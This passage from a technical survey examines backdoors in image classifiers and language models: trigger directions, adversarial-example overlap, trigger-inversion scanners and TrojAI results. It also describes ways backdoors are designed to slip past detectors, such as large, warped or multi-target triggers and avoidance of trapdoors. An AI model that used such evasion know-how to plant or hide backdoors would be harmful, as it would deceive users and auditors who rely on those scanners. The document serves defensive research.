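Mu and colleagues also looked inside the models. For each picture they took the activations just before the layer that computes the class scores, and measured the ℓ2 distance between the adversarial version and the triggered version:

| Trigger | Distance, perturbation made on a clean model | Distance, perturbation made on the backdoored model | Reduction |
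|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 102.6 | 85.1 | 17% |
| Input-specific pattern | 40.4 | 28.7 | 29% |
| Blended image | 124.2 | 75.1 | 40% |
| Faint sinusoidal stripes | 135.9 | 78.2 | 42% |
| WaNet warp | 48.1 | 15.9 | 67% |

They suggest that poisoned training makes certain neurons respond to the trigger, and that an adversarial attack tends to activate the same neurons. The distances are weaker evidence for this than they look. The class scores come directly from these activations, so two pictures that a model classifies as "frog" will have similar activations, whatever caused that classification. If planting a backdoor makes the model assign more adversarial examples to the target class, that alone will shrink the distances.

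### The linear-model argument

Mu and colleagues support their finding with a theorem about linear classifiers. Suppose that clean pictures vary only within some subspace and that the trigger P, a fixed pattern added to the picture, is perpendicular to it. Training penalises large weights. A classifier trained on clean pictures then has no weight along P, because such a weight would incur the penalty without improving any answer. Once some training pictures of the target class c carry the trigger, a weight along P does help. The weights of class j become

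w_j = (a part within the subspace) + u_j P

where u_c is positive and grows with the number of poisoned pictures, while u_j is zero or negative for every other class.

Now take the perturbation δ of a given ℓ2 length that most increases the lead of class c over the correct class, averaged over pictures. As with any linear score, the best δ points along the difference between the weights:

δ ∝ αP + v

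Here α is the average difference between u_c and the u of the correct class, and v is the average difference between the weights within the subspace. The first term is the trigger. The attacker recovers part of it without having seen it, because the poisoning encoded it in the weights.

The theorem gives a lower bound on the share of δ's length that lies along P. Even with the most favourable values, this bound is only (√2 − 1)/√((√2 − 1)² + 1), or about 0.38, which guarantees that the angle between the perturbation and the trigger is at most 67.5 degrees. The true angle may be smaller, but 67.5 degrees is far from a close match, so the bound does not establish Mu and colleagues' conclusion that δ is very similar to the trigger.

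A bigger gap is that the attack in the theorem is aimed at the target class, c. The theorem also assumes a perturbation budget too small to move an image from one non-target class to another, so c is the only wrong class the attack can reach. This explains why an attack aimed at c would pick up the trigger, but not why an untargeted attack, which can end in any class, should end in c.

### Why the choice of norm matters

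The theorem uses an ℓ2 budget, whereas most experiments use ℓ∞. A toy example illustrates how much this difference can matter. Suppose the target class's lead over the correct class is a weighted sum of 101 inputs, in which 100 ordinary inputs have a weight of 0.1 each and one trigger input has a weight of 5.

With an ℓ2 budget, the best attack changes each input in proportion to its weight, so each input's contribution to the shift is proportional to its weight squared. The ordinary inputs together contribute 100 × 0.1² = 1 part, and the trigger input contributes 5² = 25 parts, or 96% of the total. With an ℓ∞ budget, the attack changes every input by ε. The ordinary inputs together contribute 100 × 0.1 × ε = 10ε, and the trigger input contributes 5ε, which is a third of the total.

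| Budget | Largest shift with the backdoor | Trigger's share of it | Largest shift if the trigger input had no weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 5.1ε | 96% | 1ε |
| ℓ∞ | 15ε | 33% | 10ε |

The backdoor makes an ℓ2 attack five times as powerful, but an ℓ∞ attack only one and a half times as powerful. If the model had 3,072 ordinary inputs instead of 100, the trigger's share of the ℓ∞ attack's effect would drop to 1.6%.

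The toy case resembles a patch trigger, where a model reacts strongly to a handful of pixel values. The common budget of 8/255 lets each pixel change by only about 3% of the range from black to white. If a trigger is instead faint and covers the whole image, PGD may reproduce much of it within the budget, because it can make thousands of small changes at once. ℓ∞ attacks should therefore find whole-image triggers more easily than patches.

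### Conflicting results from 2026

Two studies published in March 2026 tested the claim again. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* ran untargeted PGD on backdoored ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10 and found no bias towards the target class, which was among the least common wrong answers. With the WaNet trigger, only 1.03% of the pictures were classified as the target class. Targeted PGD with the same ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, however, moved 98.18% of pictures into the target class on the BadNets model. The target class was therefore reachable from almost every picture, but another class was usually nearer.

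Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, found that the answer depends on the trigger and the dataset. They downloaded backdoored vision transformers from BackdoorBench and attacked 3,200 pictures on each. The table gives the number that ended in the target class, at three poisoning rates:

| Trigger | CIFAR-10: 1% | 5% | 10% | CIFAR-100: 1% | 5% | 10% |
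|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 454 | 472 | 628 | 19 | 175 | 243 |
| Optimised patch (TrojanNN) | 586 | 637 | 571 | 19 | 24 | 22 |
| Blended image | 673 | 585 | 623 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Faint noise that differs by picture (SSBA) | 538 | 544 | 509 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| WaNet warp | 366 | 1,111 | 1,203 | 60 | 60 | 128 |
| Fewer colour levels (BPP) | 1,029 | 1,898 | 656 | 925 | 999 | 1,327 |
| *Even spread* | *356* | *356* | *356* | *32* | *32* | *32* |

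On CIFAR-10, every count is above an even share, though some only slightly. On CIFAR-100, between 29% and 41% of the pictures still go to the target class with BPP, but fewer than an even share do with the blended image or the faint noise. Karayalçin and colleagues conclude that the bias is largely confined to datasets with few classes. That is true of the percentages, but an even share also shrinks as the number of classes grows. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, an even share would be 16 pictures, and the nine models they tested each sent between 92 and 2,224 to the target class.

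If the target class receives more than an even share of the adversarial examples, that doesn't prove the backdoor is the cause, because adversarial examples don't always spread evenly over the other classes either. On the CIFAR-100 models with BadNets and WaNet triggers, some other classes received about as many pictures as the target did. The target's count also varies for reasons unrelated to the amount of poison. With BPP on CIFAR-10, it rises from 1,029 to 1,898 as the poisoning rate goes from 1% to 5%, then drops to 656 at 10%. With one model per setting, it is hard to tell how much of this variation is chance.

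The three CIFAR-10 experiments differ in many ways:

| | Mu and colleagues | *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* | Karayalçin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | WideResNet and PreAct ResNet-18 | ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet | ViT-B/16 vision transformers |
| Clean accuracy of the backdoored models | 84% to 95% | About 79% | About 95% on average |
| Poisoning rate | 10% | 5% or 10% | 1%, 5% or 10% |
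| Budget and steps | Chosen separately for each backdoor | ℓ∞ 8/255, 20 steps | ℓ∞ 8/255, 5 steps |
| Share ending in the target class | Over 40% | 1.03% for WaNet | At 5% poisoning, 15% for BadNets and 59% for BPP |

Differences in backdoor strength could explain part of the conflict. Mu and colleagues' WaNet model assigned 99.5% of warped pictures to the target class. The ResNet-18 in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* did so for only 60.29%, and PGD is less likely to find a backdoor that the model has only partly learned. But in the same paper, the BadNets patch worked on 97.30% of pictures, and that model showed no bias either.

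Low clean accuracy is another possible explanation. A model that misclassifies a fifth of ordinary pictures probably places many others close to a boundary between two ordinary classes, and an untargeted attack will tend to cross that boundary first. However, Mu and colleagues' BadNets model was only moderately more accurate, at 85.55%. The choice of target may matter too. All the backdoors in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* targeted class 0, which is aeroplanes in CIFAR-10. If a clean model of that kind rarely gives "aeroplane" as a wrong answer, a weak pull towards it would be hard to see. Mu and colleagues avoided this problem by using each class as the target in turn.

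The attack settings deserve the most suspicion. Mu and colleagues adjusted them for each backdoor, so they could have picked the values that showed the effect most clearly. As the toy case suggests, a different norm or a larger budget could also change how much an attack relies on the trigger. The number of steps seems less important, because extra steps mostly push a picture deeper into the wrong class it has already reached. Running one study's attack on another study's models would help separate these explanations.

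### The backdoor direction

Counting wrong answers can't show whether a perturbation works in the same way as the trigger. Both 2026 studies therefore compare what happens inside the model. Let h(x) be the activations at some layer for picture x. The backdoor direction is the average shift that the trigger T causes there:

r = average over pictures of [ h(T(x)) − h(x) ]

Calculating r requires the trigger, so this is a tool for researchers and not for a defender who has only the model.

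Karayalçin and colleagues first checked that the direction r has a causal role. A vision transformer cuts a picture into squares and keeps a list of numbers for each, plus one more list that collects information for the final answer. Every layer adds its output to these lists. When the researchers added r to all the lists for clean pictures, 93.7% of the pictures moved to the target class. Subtracting r from all the lists for triggered pictures restored the correct answer for 53.8% of them. When the researchers changed only the list used for the final answer, these figures fell to 67.6% and 21.3%.

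They then removed the direction from the weights. With r̂ for r scaled to length 1, they replaced each matrix W that writes to the lists by

W_new = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

Multiplying the new matrix on the left by r̂ᵀ gives r̂ᵀW − r̂ᵀW = 0, so its output has no component along r̂. Across 33 models, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The exception was the blended-image trigger on CIFAR-100, which still worked on 53.9% of pictures at 5% poisoning. For the other triggers, a single direction accounts for most of the backdoor's effect.

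To see whether PGD uses that direction, they measured the cosine similarity between it and the shift each perturbation caused in the activations used for the final answer. A negative value means the perturbation moved the activations the opposite way. The averages below are for CIFAR-100 at 10% poisoning. In each cell, the first figure is for images that ended up in the target class and the second is for all the others.

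| Trigger | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.07 / 0.01 | 0.29 / −0.02 |
| WaNet warp | 0.68 / −0.13 | 0.68 / −0.12 | 0.73 / −0.06 |
| BPP | 0.80 / 0.23 | 0.81 / 0.14 | 0.87 / 0.12 |

With WaNet and BPP, the perturbations that reached the target class had already shifted the network's activations along the backdoor direction by the middle of the network. With BadNets, the similarity appears only near the end, where activations become similar for any two images assigned the same class, and Karayalçin and colleagues attribute it mostly to the shared class. This difference fits the expectation that an ℓ∞ attack can imitate a faint whole-image trigger but not a bright patch.

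The CIFAR-10 results are less consistent. At 5% poisoning, BPP again shows a clear difference, with 0.65 against 0.17 in layer 8. With WaNet, 1,111 pictures reached the target class, three times an even share, but their average similarity in that layer was only 0.12. The similarity varied widely between pictures, so some may have followed the backdoor while others didn't. With the faint-noise trigger, 544 pictures reached the target class, but their average similarity in layer 8 was −0.31, which means that on average they moved against the backdoor direction. A high count in the target class is therefore weak evidence that PGD has found the backdoor.

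These similarities are only correlations. A more direct test would be to run the PGD images that reached the target class through the model again, remove the backdoor direction from the model's activations, and count how many images are still assigned to that class.

### Alternative triggers

If many different changes to a picture can move its activations along the backdoor direction, then the attacker's own trigger is only one of several keys. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* calls the others alternative triggers: changes that look different from the original trigger but activate the same backdoor. To find them, the researchers extended targeted PGD. At each step, their feature-guided attack increases

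−L(x, c, θ) + β · (h(x) · d)

where d is the backdoor direction scaled to length 1 and h(x) is the activations just before the class scores. The first term moves the picture towards the target class, and the second rewards movement along the backdoor direction, with β setting its weight.

With an ℓ∞ budget of 32/255, the feature-guided attack sent 99.78% of CIFAR-10 pictures to the target class on the BadNets model and 100% on the WaNet model. The paper compares the WaNet result with the 1.03% for untargeted PGD, but that attack wasn't aimed at the target class and had a quarter of the budget. Plain targeted PGD is the fairer comparison, and at 32/255 it did at least as well as the feature-guided attack on all 12 ResNet-18 models. The feature-guided attack's extra term is meant to make the perturbation follow the backdoor direction and doesn't make the attack stronger.

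The paper also argues that alternative triggers must exist. In outline:

1. The trigger shifts the activations of most pictures in roughly the same direction, d.
2. The weights for the target class have a large component along d, so any shift in that direction raises the target class's score.
3. The network turns a large number of pixel values into a much smaller number of activations, so many different changes to a picture have nearly the same effect on the activations.
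4. Some of those changes will therefore cause a shift along d without looking like the trigger.

To support the second step, the researchers moved the activations of 100 clean pictures along d and measured the probability of the target class. It rose from about 7% to about 90% when the activations had moved 60% as far as the trigger usually moves them.

The third step is easy to quantify for CIFAR-10, where a picture has 3,072 values and the layer has 512 activations. For very small changes the network is approximately linear, so at least 3,072 − 512 = 2,560 independent directions leave the activations almost unchanged. Adding a small change in one of these directions to a triggered picture gives another picture that activates the backdoor. The trigger therefore isn't unique, but the new picture may look almost the same as the old one. The argument puts no upper limit on how much a clean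 picture must change to activate the backdoor, so it doesn't show that a change within 8/255 is enough for a given picture.

The same argument applies to clean models. Real frogs also shift the activations in a typical direction, the weights for "frog" also point that way, and many changes to a picture of a lorry could produce the same shift. By this reasoning, every class has alternative triggers, which are just targeted adversarial examples. One of the paper's definitions has the same problem, since it counts every set of activations classified as the target class as part of the "backdoor region". If PGD changed a picture using ordinary frog features, that picture would count as having activated the backdoor.

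The alternative triggers are also computed separately for each picture, so in practice they behave like adversarial examples. The paper suggests looking for a single alternative trigger that works on many pictures and models, which would be much stronger evidence.

### The missing control

A 98% success rate for targeted PGD on a backdoored model is weak evidence that the attack uses the backdoor unless the same attack succeeds less often on a clean model. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* doesn't report that comparison. Its only test of clean models used the original trigger patterns, which produced the target class about as often as chance, and the paper infers from this that these models had no backdoor region.

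The attack may well have succeeded on a clean CIFAR-10 model too, since targeted attacks that take repeated small steps also work against ordinary classifiers on most pictures. If a clean model also gave a figure near 98%, the alternative triggers would have almost no planted effect in the sense of the previous section.

In the toy case, testing at a single attack budget could miss a real difference between the models. If the target class needs a gain of 1 to win, an ℓ∞ attack needs a budget of 0.067 with the backdoor and 0.1 without it. The attack succeeds on both models above 0.1 and fails on both below 0.067. The results differ only at budgets in between, so the comparison should cover a range of budgets.

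Some of the paper's own results hint at a genuine effect. These are the success rates of targeted PGD at 8/255 on backdoored ResNet-18 models:

| Dataset | BadNets patch | Blended image | WaNet warp | Input-specific pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.18% | 96.99% | 99.07% | 22.34% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.19% | 72.90% | 83.05% | 7.14% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 34.49% | 91.50% | 50.56% | 10.70% |

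On Tiny-ImageNet, the attack succeeded far more often on the model with the blended trigger than on the one with the patch, although the architecture, dataset and target class were the same, so the blended trigger may well have helped. On CIFAR-10, targeted PGD worked on 99.07% of images for the WaNet model, while the model's real trigger worked on only 60.29%. Much of PGD's success on that model must have come from something other than what the warp itself activates.

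Another useful control would be to aim the attack at each of the other classes of the same backdoored model. If the target class were much easier to reach than the others in the backdoored model but not in a clean one, the backdoor would be the likely reason. Mu and colleagues did include a clean model for untargeted attacks, which is a considerable strength of their experiment. Karayalçin and colleagues used published backdoored models and compared the counts across triggers and classes.

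### Attacking triggered pictures

The test can also run in reverse, using PGD to move a picture that already carries the trigger out of the target class. According to Karayalçin and colleagues, *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that such pictures often return to their original class, and that PGD needs many more steps to change their label than for clean pictures.

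Karayalçin and colleagues saw a similar but weaker tendency in vision transformers, using 15 steps at 8/255. For six of the seven triggers on CIFAR-100 at 5% poisoning, 21% to 32% of the triggered pictures returned to their original class, where an even spread across classes would give 1%. For the seventh, TrojanNN, the paper gives both 45.9% and a count equivalent to 6%. On CIFAR-10, the share was 69% for BadNets and 31% for BPP.

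Pictures may return to their original class because the trigger adds evidence for the target class without removing the evidence for the original one. Once PGD cancels the added evidence, the original class is often the strongest one left. The activations support this explanation. For five of the CIFAR-100 triggers, the perturbation's average similarity to the backdoor direction was between −0.64 and −0.92 by layer 9 for pictures that returned to their original class. It was nearly as negative for pictures that ended in another class, so undoing the trigger's effect seems to be part of leaving the target class, whichever class the picture ends in.

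The BadNets result is the most informative because a budget of 8/255 can barely dim a white patch, so the patch was still clearly visible in the images that the model now classified correctly. PGD must have cancelled the patch's effect inside the network, probably by changing the rest of the image. An ℓ∞ attack may thus be able to counteract a patch even if it cannot imitate one.

### Planting a weakness to catch attackers

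A defender can also use the connection by planting a backdoor on purpose. Shan, Wenger and colleagues proposed this in *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019) and called the planted weakness a trapdoor. The defender knows the trapdoor's pattern and the activations it causes. If an attacker's search for adversarial examples finds the trapdoor, the resulting images cause similar activations, and the defender can flag them. Mu and colleagues cite this work as agreeing with their observation, although they aim to remove backdoors rather than detect adversarial examples.

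The defender can choose the pattern, unlike researchers studying someone else's backdoor. The results for vision transformers suggest that a faint pattern spread over the whole picture would catch more ℓ∞ attacks than a small patch. But the faint-noise trigger attracted 2,224 of 3,200 pictures on one Tiny-ImageNet model and only 2 on the corresponding CIFAR-100 model, so the defender would have to test each trapdoor.

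An attacker who suspects a trapdoor can also try to avoid it. The feature-guided attack rewards movement along a known backdoor direction, and a negative β would penalise that movement instead. The attacker would first need to estimate the direction, which is harder without the trigger pattern. But if the model still has its ordinary fragile features, there may be many other ways to cause a misclassification.

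## Detecting backdoors by searching for the trigger

A user who has downloaded a model doesn't know the trigger or the target class, but can search for both. In trigger inversion, the user looks for one small pattern that makes the model assign nearly every picture to the same class. Such a pattern is a better sign of a backdoor than a successful targeted attack on a single picture, because those attacks usually succeed on clean models too.

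### Neural Cleanse

Most later methods build on work from 2019 by Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*. It starts from a simple bound. If a 3 × 3 patch makes a model label every picture "frog", then the smallest pattern with that effect covers at most nine pixels. For a class that no attacker has targeted, the smallest such pattern should be much larger. The method therefore compares the classes of a single model with one another:

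1. Pick a class c as the suspected target, and start with a random mask m and pattern t.
2. Apply them to clean pictures with the formula for a BadNets patch, x′ = (1−m)x + m·t. The mask values may lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so that gradient descent can adjust them.
3. Change m and t to minimise the average over the clean pictures of

   L(x′, c, θ) + λ‖m‖₁

   where ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask values. Adjust λ along the way so that more than 99% of the pictures end in class c.
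4. Repeat this for every class and record the final mask sizes.
5. Flag any class whose mask is abnormally small.

"Abnormally small" needs a definition. Let s be the mask size of one class and M the median size over all classes. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of the distances |s − M|, and the anomaly score of a class is

|s − M| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its score exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

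Suppose a ten-class model yields masks of size 70, 75, 68, 80, 72, 77, 65, 74, 71 and 12. The median is 71.5. The sorted distances from it are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 3.5, 5.5, 6.5, 8.5 and 59.5, so the MAD is 3.5 and the denominator is about 5.19. The last class scores 59.5/5.19, or about 11.5, far above the threshold. Using the ordinary mean and standard deviation would give it a score of only 2.9, because the outlier itself inflates the standard deviation.

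Suppose instead that the model is clean and its smallest mask is 55 rather than 12. The median and the MAD stay the same, and the score is 16.5/5.19, or about 3.2, which is a false alarm. The mask is only 23% smaller than the median, but the other nine sizes are so close together that any mask below about 61 counts as abnormal.

Wang and colleagues interpret a score above 2 as a probability of more than 95% that the class is an outlier, which is different from the probability of a backdoor. If the mask sizes of clean models followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean classes would fall below the lower limit by chance, and a clean ten-class model would have roughly a 21% chance of at least one false alarm.

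The method did better in Wang and colleagues' own tests. Six backdoored models for recognising digits, road signs or faces all scored above 3, and the matching clean models all scored below 2. But on a backdoored face recogniser with 1,283 classes, the method flagged 23 other classes as well as the correct one. It also took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping every search early and then finishing only those for the 100 most suspicious classes and 100 random ones.

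### Triggers that the search can miss

Neural Cleanse assumes that a backdoor has one small, fixed trigger that replaces pixels and causes pictures of every class to be classified as one target class. An attacker can design a backdoor that violates any of these assumptions.

| Assumption | What breaks it | Why the search fails |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger is small | A large patch | The target's mask is no smaller than the others |
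| It overwrites or blends pixels | A warp, a colour filter, fewer colour levels | No single mask and pattern can describe the change |
| It is the same in every picture | Input-specific triggers | There is no common pattern to recover |
| It has one target class | Separate triggers for many classes | Small masks become normal |
| It works on every other class | A trigger for one source class, or one that moves each class to the next | No small mask sends all pictures to one class |

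The largest trigger that the search can detect depends on the task. For road signs, Wang and colleagues could not detect white squares larger than 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. In a face recognition task with 1,283 people, they detected triggers covering up to 39% of the image, because the clean classes needed larger masks.

A faint blend is large by this measure even though people barely notice it. Its mask has the value α at every pixel, so with α = 0.2 the mask size for a 32 × 32 picture is about 205, compared with 9 for a 3 × 3 patch. In clean CIFAR-10 models the search typically ends with masks of about 50, so it will find a blended trigger only if a much smaller part of the pattern activates the backdoor.

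When several classes are targets, the search can still find their small masks, but the score can fail to flag them. If five of the ten classes in the example had masks of 12 and the others had 68, 70, 72, 75 and 80, the median would be 40 and the MAD 28, so each infected class would score only 0.67. In the road-sign model, scores became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own triggers. The infected classes still had the smallest masks, so a person looking at all the sizes could have noticed two groups.

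### Wider searches

A search that starts from a random pattern may find an ordinary feature of the target class, such as the wings of an aeroplane, rather than the trigger. In *Universal Soldier*, Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) start from a universal perturbation instead. They changed the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues so that each step pushes a picture towards the suspected class. They then used a mask to reduce the result to its most important pixels. For CIFAR-10 they used 300 clean pictures, whereas they gave Neural Cleanse the whole training set.

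| Models | Number | Flagged by Neural Cleanse | Flagged by Universal Soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 65 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, patch of 2 × 2 or 3 × 3 pixels | 100 | 93 | 98 |
| Ten ImageNet classes, larger patch | 45 | 44 | 44 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 × 4 patch planted by a stronger attack | 15 | 11 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10, input-specific trigger | 15 | 0 | 15 |

For ordinary patches the gain is small. The last row is less decisive than it looks, because the masks that Neural Cleanse found there had an average size of 0.0. A mask of size zero changes nothing, so the search must have failed, and better settings might have helped it. Xu and colleagues also report a scanning time of 267 seconds on ImageNet models, against 1,154 for Neural Cleanse, and say that one universal perturbation can serve for several similar models. Reusing a perturbation saves time, but one computed on another model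 can't contain the trigger of the model being scanned, so it is only a convenient starting point.

Warps and filters need a different description of the trigger. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, replace the patch formula with

x′ = φ⁻¹( (1−m)φ(x) + m·t )

where φ converts the picture into some other representation and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ leaves the picture unchanged, this is the formula of Neural Cleanse. Two small neural networks stand in for φ and φ⁻¹, and the search trains them together with the mask and the pattern.

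A search this flexible could turn any picture into a convincing example of the target class, so UNICORN adds restrictions. The altered picture must look like the original, and the mask must stay small. The search also marks about a tenth of the activations at an inner layer as belonging to the backdoor, copies them into the activations of an unrelated picture, and requires the model to choose the target class there too. Across eight kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including WaNet and three photo filters, the recovered triggers worked on 95.60% of pictures on average. We can't get a detection rate from this figure without also knowing how well the same search does on clean models and on the classes that nobody targeted.

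A related method searches in activation space. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, observed that existing searches miss triggers such as a change of image style, which have no fixed pixel pattern. Inside the network, the activations that carry the backdoor take nearly the same values for every triggered picture, whatever else it shows. The method therefore looks for a transformation that produces such constant activations. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, report a detection accuracy of 93% for this method in tests that included BadNets and WaNet.

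Backdoors with many source and target classes require a search for each pair. That means 90 searches for CIFAR-10 and 1,806 for the 43 road signs. It also brings many false alarms, because a small pattern may turn cats into dogs in a clean model, as the natural backdoors described earlier suggest. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *UMD*, tell the two apart by checking whether a pattern transfers between pairs. For pairs a and b, they compute

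T(a, b) = share of pictures from b's source class that the pattern recovered for a sends to b's target class

If a planted trigger turns aeroplanes into cars and birds into cats, a pattern recovered from the aeroplanes should also turn birds into cats, since both pairs of classes depend on the same trigger. A natural pattern that turns cats into dogs is unlikely to turn lorries into ships. UMD groups the pairs whose patterns transfer to one another and raises an alarm if the group's patterns are also unusually small. Its average detection accuracy exceeded that of the best earlier methods by 17% on CIFAR-10, 4% on GTSRB and 8% on Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet.

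All these methods need gradients. A user who can only submit pictures can use black-box techniques like those used for adversarial examples, but each candidate trigger has to be tested on a whole set of pictures, so the number of queries grows quickly. Riaz and Yu (2026), in *Low-ASR Backdoors*, list AEVA, B3D and DeBackdoor as scanners of this kind. They also report that backdoors built to evade scanners got past DeBackdoor, Neural Cleanse and two other defences.

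*Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2020) detects backdoors without searching for a trigger. The method feeds a few specially prepared patterns to the suspect network and uses the outputs to judge whether it has a backdoor. This is much faster than searching, but doesn't give the user a trigger to examine.

### Results of the TrojAI programme

The largest test of scanners so far is TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It began in 2020, and Reese and colleagues published its final report in January 2026. In each round, teams received example models, some backdoored, and submitted detectors that the organisers ran on models the teams had not seen.

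The main measure was the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random backdoored model than to a random clean one. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The table covers six of the rounds in which several teams that relied mainly on trigger inversion took part:

| Round | Best team's AUC | Weakest team's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
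| Image classification, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Sentiment of a text, April 2021 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Names in a text, May 2021 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Answering questions, September 2021 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

In a later image round, in September 2022, the reported AUC was 0.86. In two rounds on object-detection models, it was 0.96 and 0.93. A trigger in these models may affect any object anywhere in the picture, so the search space is enormous. Existing scanners needed about 50 hours per model, but the rules allowed ten minutes. The winning approach tried all positions briefly and continued only with the most promising ones. K-Arm, a scanner for image classifiers, similarly works mostly on the classes whose masks are shrinking fastest, which cut scanning time by 62% to 99%.

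Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially for larger models. The main alternative, looking for statistical anomalies in the weights, was faster but lost accuracy as models grew. However, the published figures favour trigger inversion because they cover only the rounds in which it performed acceptably, a little more than half of the total. The teams could also tune their detectors on example models made in the same way as the hidden ones, whereas someone with a single downloaded model has no such examples. Reese and colleagues also report that overfitting to a particular round was a constant problem.

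When backdoors are rare, most of the models that even a good scanner flags can be clean. In the TrojAI rounds, typically about half of the models had a backdoor. Suppose instead that 1 in 100 downloaded models has one, and that a scanner catches 90% of these but also flags 10% of clean models. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 9 backdoored ones and 99 clean ones, so only about 8% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

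### Searching for triggers in text

A search by gradient relies on small steps, but a word can't change by 1%. The usual solution is to search over mixtures of words. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, so the search can insert a weighted average of all the tokens' lists and adjust the weights. For token i they are

wᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

where the search changes the scores z, and τ is called the temperature. With two tokens scoring 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, which isn't a real word. At 0.1 the first weight is 0.99995, practically a single token. Starting at a low temperature tends to trap the search at a poor choice, so a method called DBS lowers it gradually. Its developers tested it on 1,584 text models, and its accuracy was up to 43 percentage points higher than that of four other searches. PICCOLO,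 which also searches over mixtures, doesn't try to recover the exact trigger. It collects likely trigger words and then tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. On 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored, it reached an AUC of about 0.9.

These were mostly models that label a text or pick out parts of it. A chatbot has no short list of classes to try, because the attacker's target may be any sentence. BAIT, the winning detector in TrojAI's two rounds on large language models, searches for that sentence rather than the trigger. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to reply "Visit our shop today" whenever the trigger appears. The training also makes each word of the reply a strong cue for the next, even when the trigger is absent. BAIT therefore appends each possible first token to a set of ordinary prompts and checks how the model continues. After "Visit", a clean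 model's continuation varies with the prompt, while the backdoored model consistently gives a high probability to "our", then "shop", then "today".

On 125 language models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, while five methods that searched for trigger and target together averaged 0.61. The test included three closed OpenAI models that the researchers had backdoored through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and could examine only through their outputs. In the TrojAI rounds, BAIT scored 1.00. Another team matched that score in one round by looking for text that the model had memorised.

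Despite the perfect scores, the same report calls large language models an unsolved security problem. BAIT depends on a fixed target sentence, and there may be no such sentence to find if the trigger makes a model write insecure code or change its political slant. The programme also didn't test models with more than about seven billion parameters, a small size today. And the perfect scores were for models whose triggers all worked more than 95% of the time. When the organisers later ran four perfect-scoring detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. Detectors for question-answering models declined much less in a similar test, with a median drop in score of less than 0.05.

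### What a recovered pattern proves

When a scanner recovers a pattern, anyone can add it to new pictures and count how many the model assigns to class c. This establishes that the model has a weakness, but not that somebody planted it. A close match with the attacker's trigger would be good evidence, but only researchers who planted the backdoor themselves can make that comparison. Wang and colleagues did so for their six models:

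| Model | Mask size of planted trigger | Mask size of recovered pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Road signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces, square optimised for certain neurons | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces, watermark optimised for certain neurons | 3,598 | 574.2 |

All six recovered patterns worked on more than 97.5% of pictures. In the first four models, they appeared in the same place as the planted trigger and looked roughly like it. Some pixels were missing, as expected when the search penalises size and the network has learned only part of the trigger. In the last two models, the patterns were in other places and looked quite different.

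Wang and colleagues argue that the patterns nevertheless use the same backdoor. They looked at the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that respond most to the backdoor. In the first four models, the recovered pattern activated these neurons 74% to 89% as strongly as the planted trigger did, and in the last two about half as strongly. This is weak evidence because the layer is so late, which is also a problem with the distances that Mu and colleagues measured. In the model with the square, Wang and colleagues also switched off the 30% of neurons that responded most to the recovered pattern. The recovered pattern then worked on only 10.1% of pictures, but the planted trigger still worked on 87.3%. The two patterns must have relied partly on different neurons, so finding and disabling one does not guarantee protection against the other.

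Ex-Ray, a method from the TrojAI programme, tries to tell natural patterns from planted ones by their effect inside the network. Given a pattern that makes the classifier label cats as dogs, it first looks for the smallest set of neurons that separates real cats from real dogs, so that exchanging their activations between a cat picture and a dog picture swaps the two labels. It then finds the neurons through which the pattern acts. If the two sets largely overlap, the pattern probably just adds dog features, and Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. Adding this check raised the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of another scanner by 17% to 41%. The method assumes that planted triggers use features which real pictures of the target class lack. This is reasonable for a white square on a road sign, but less so for the hats that Khaddaj and colleagues added to pictures of cats.

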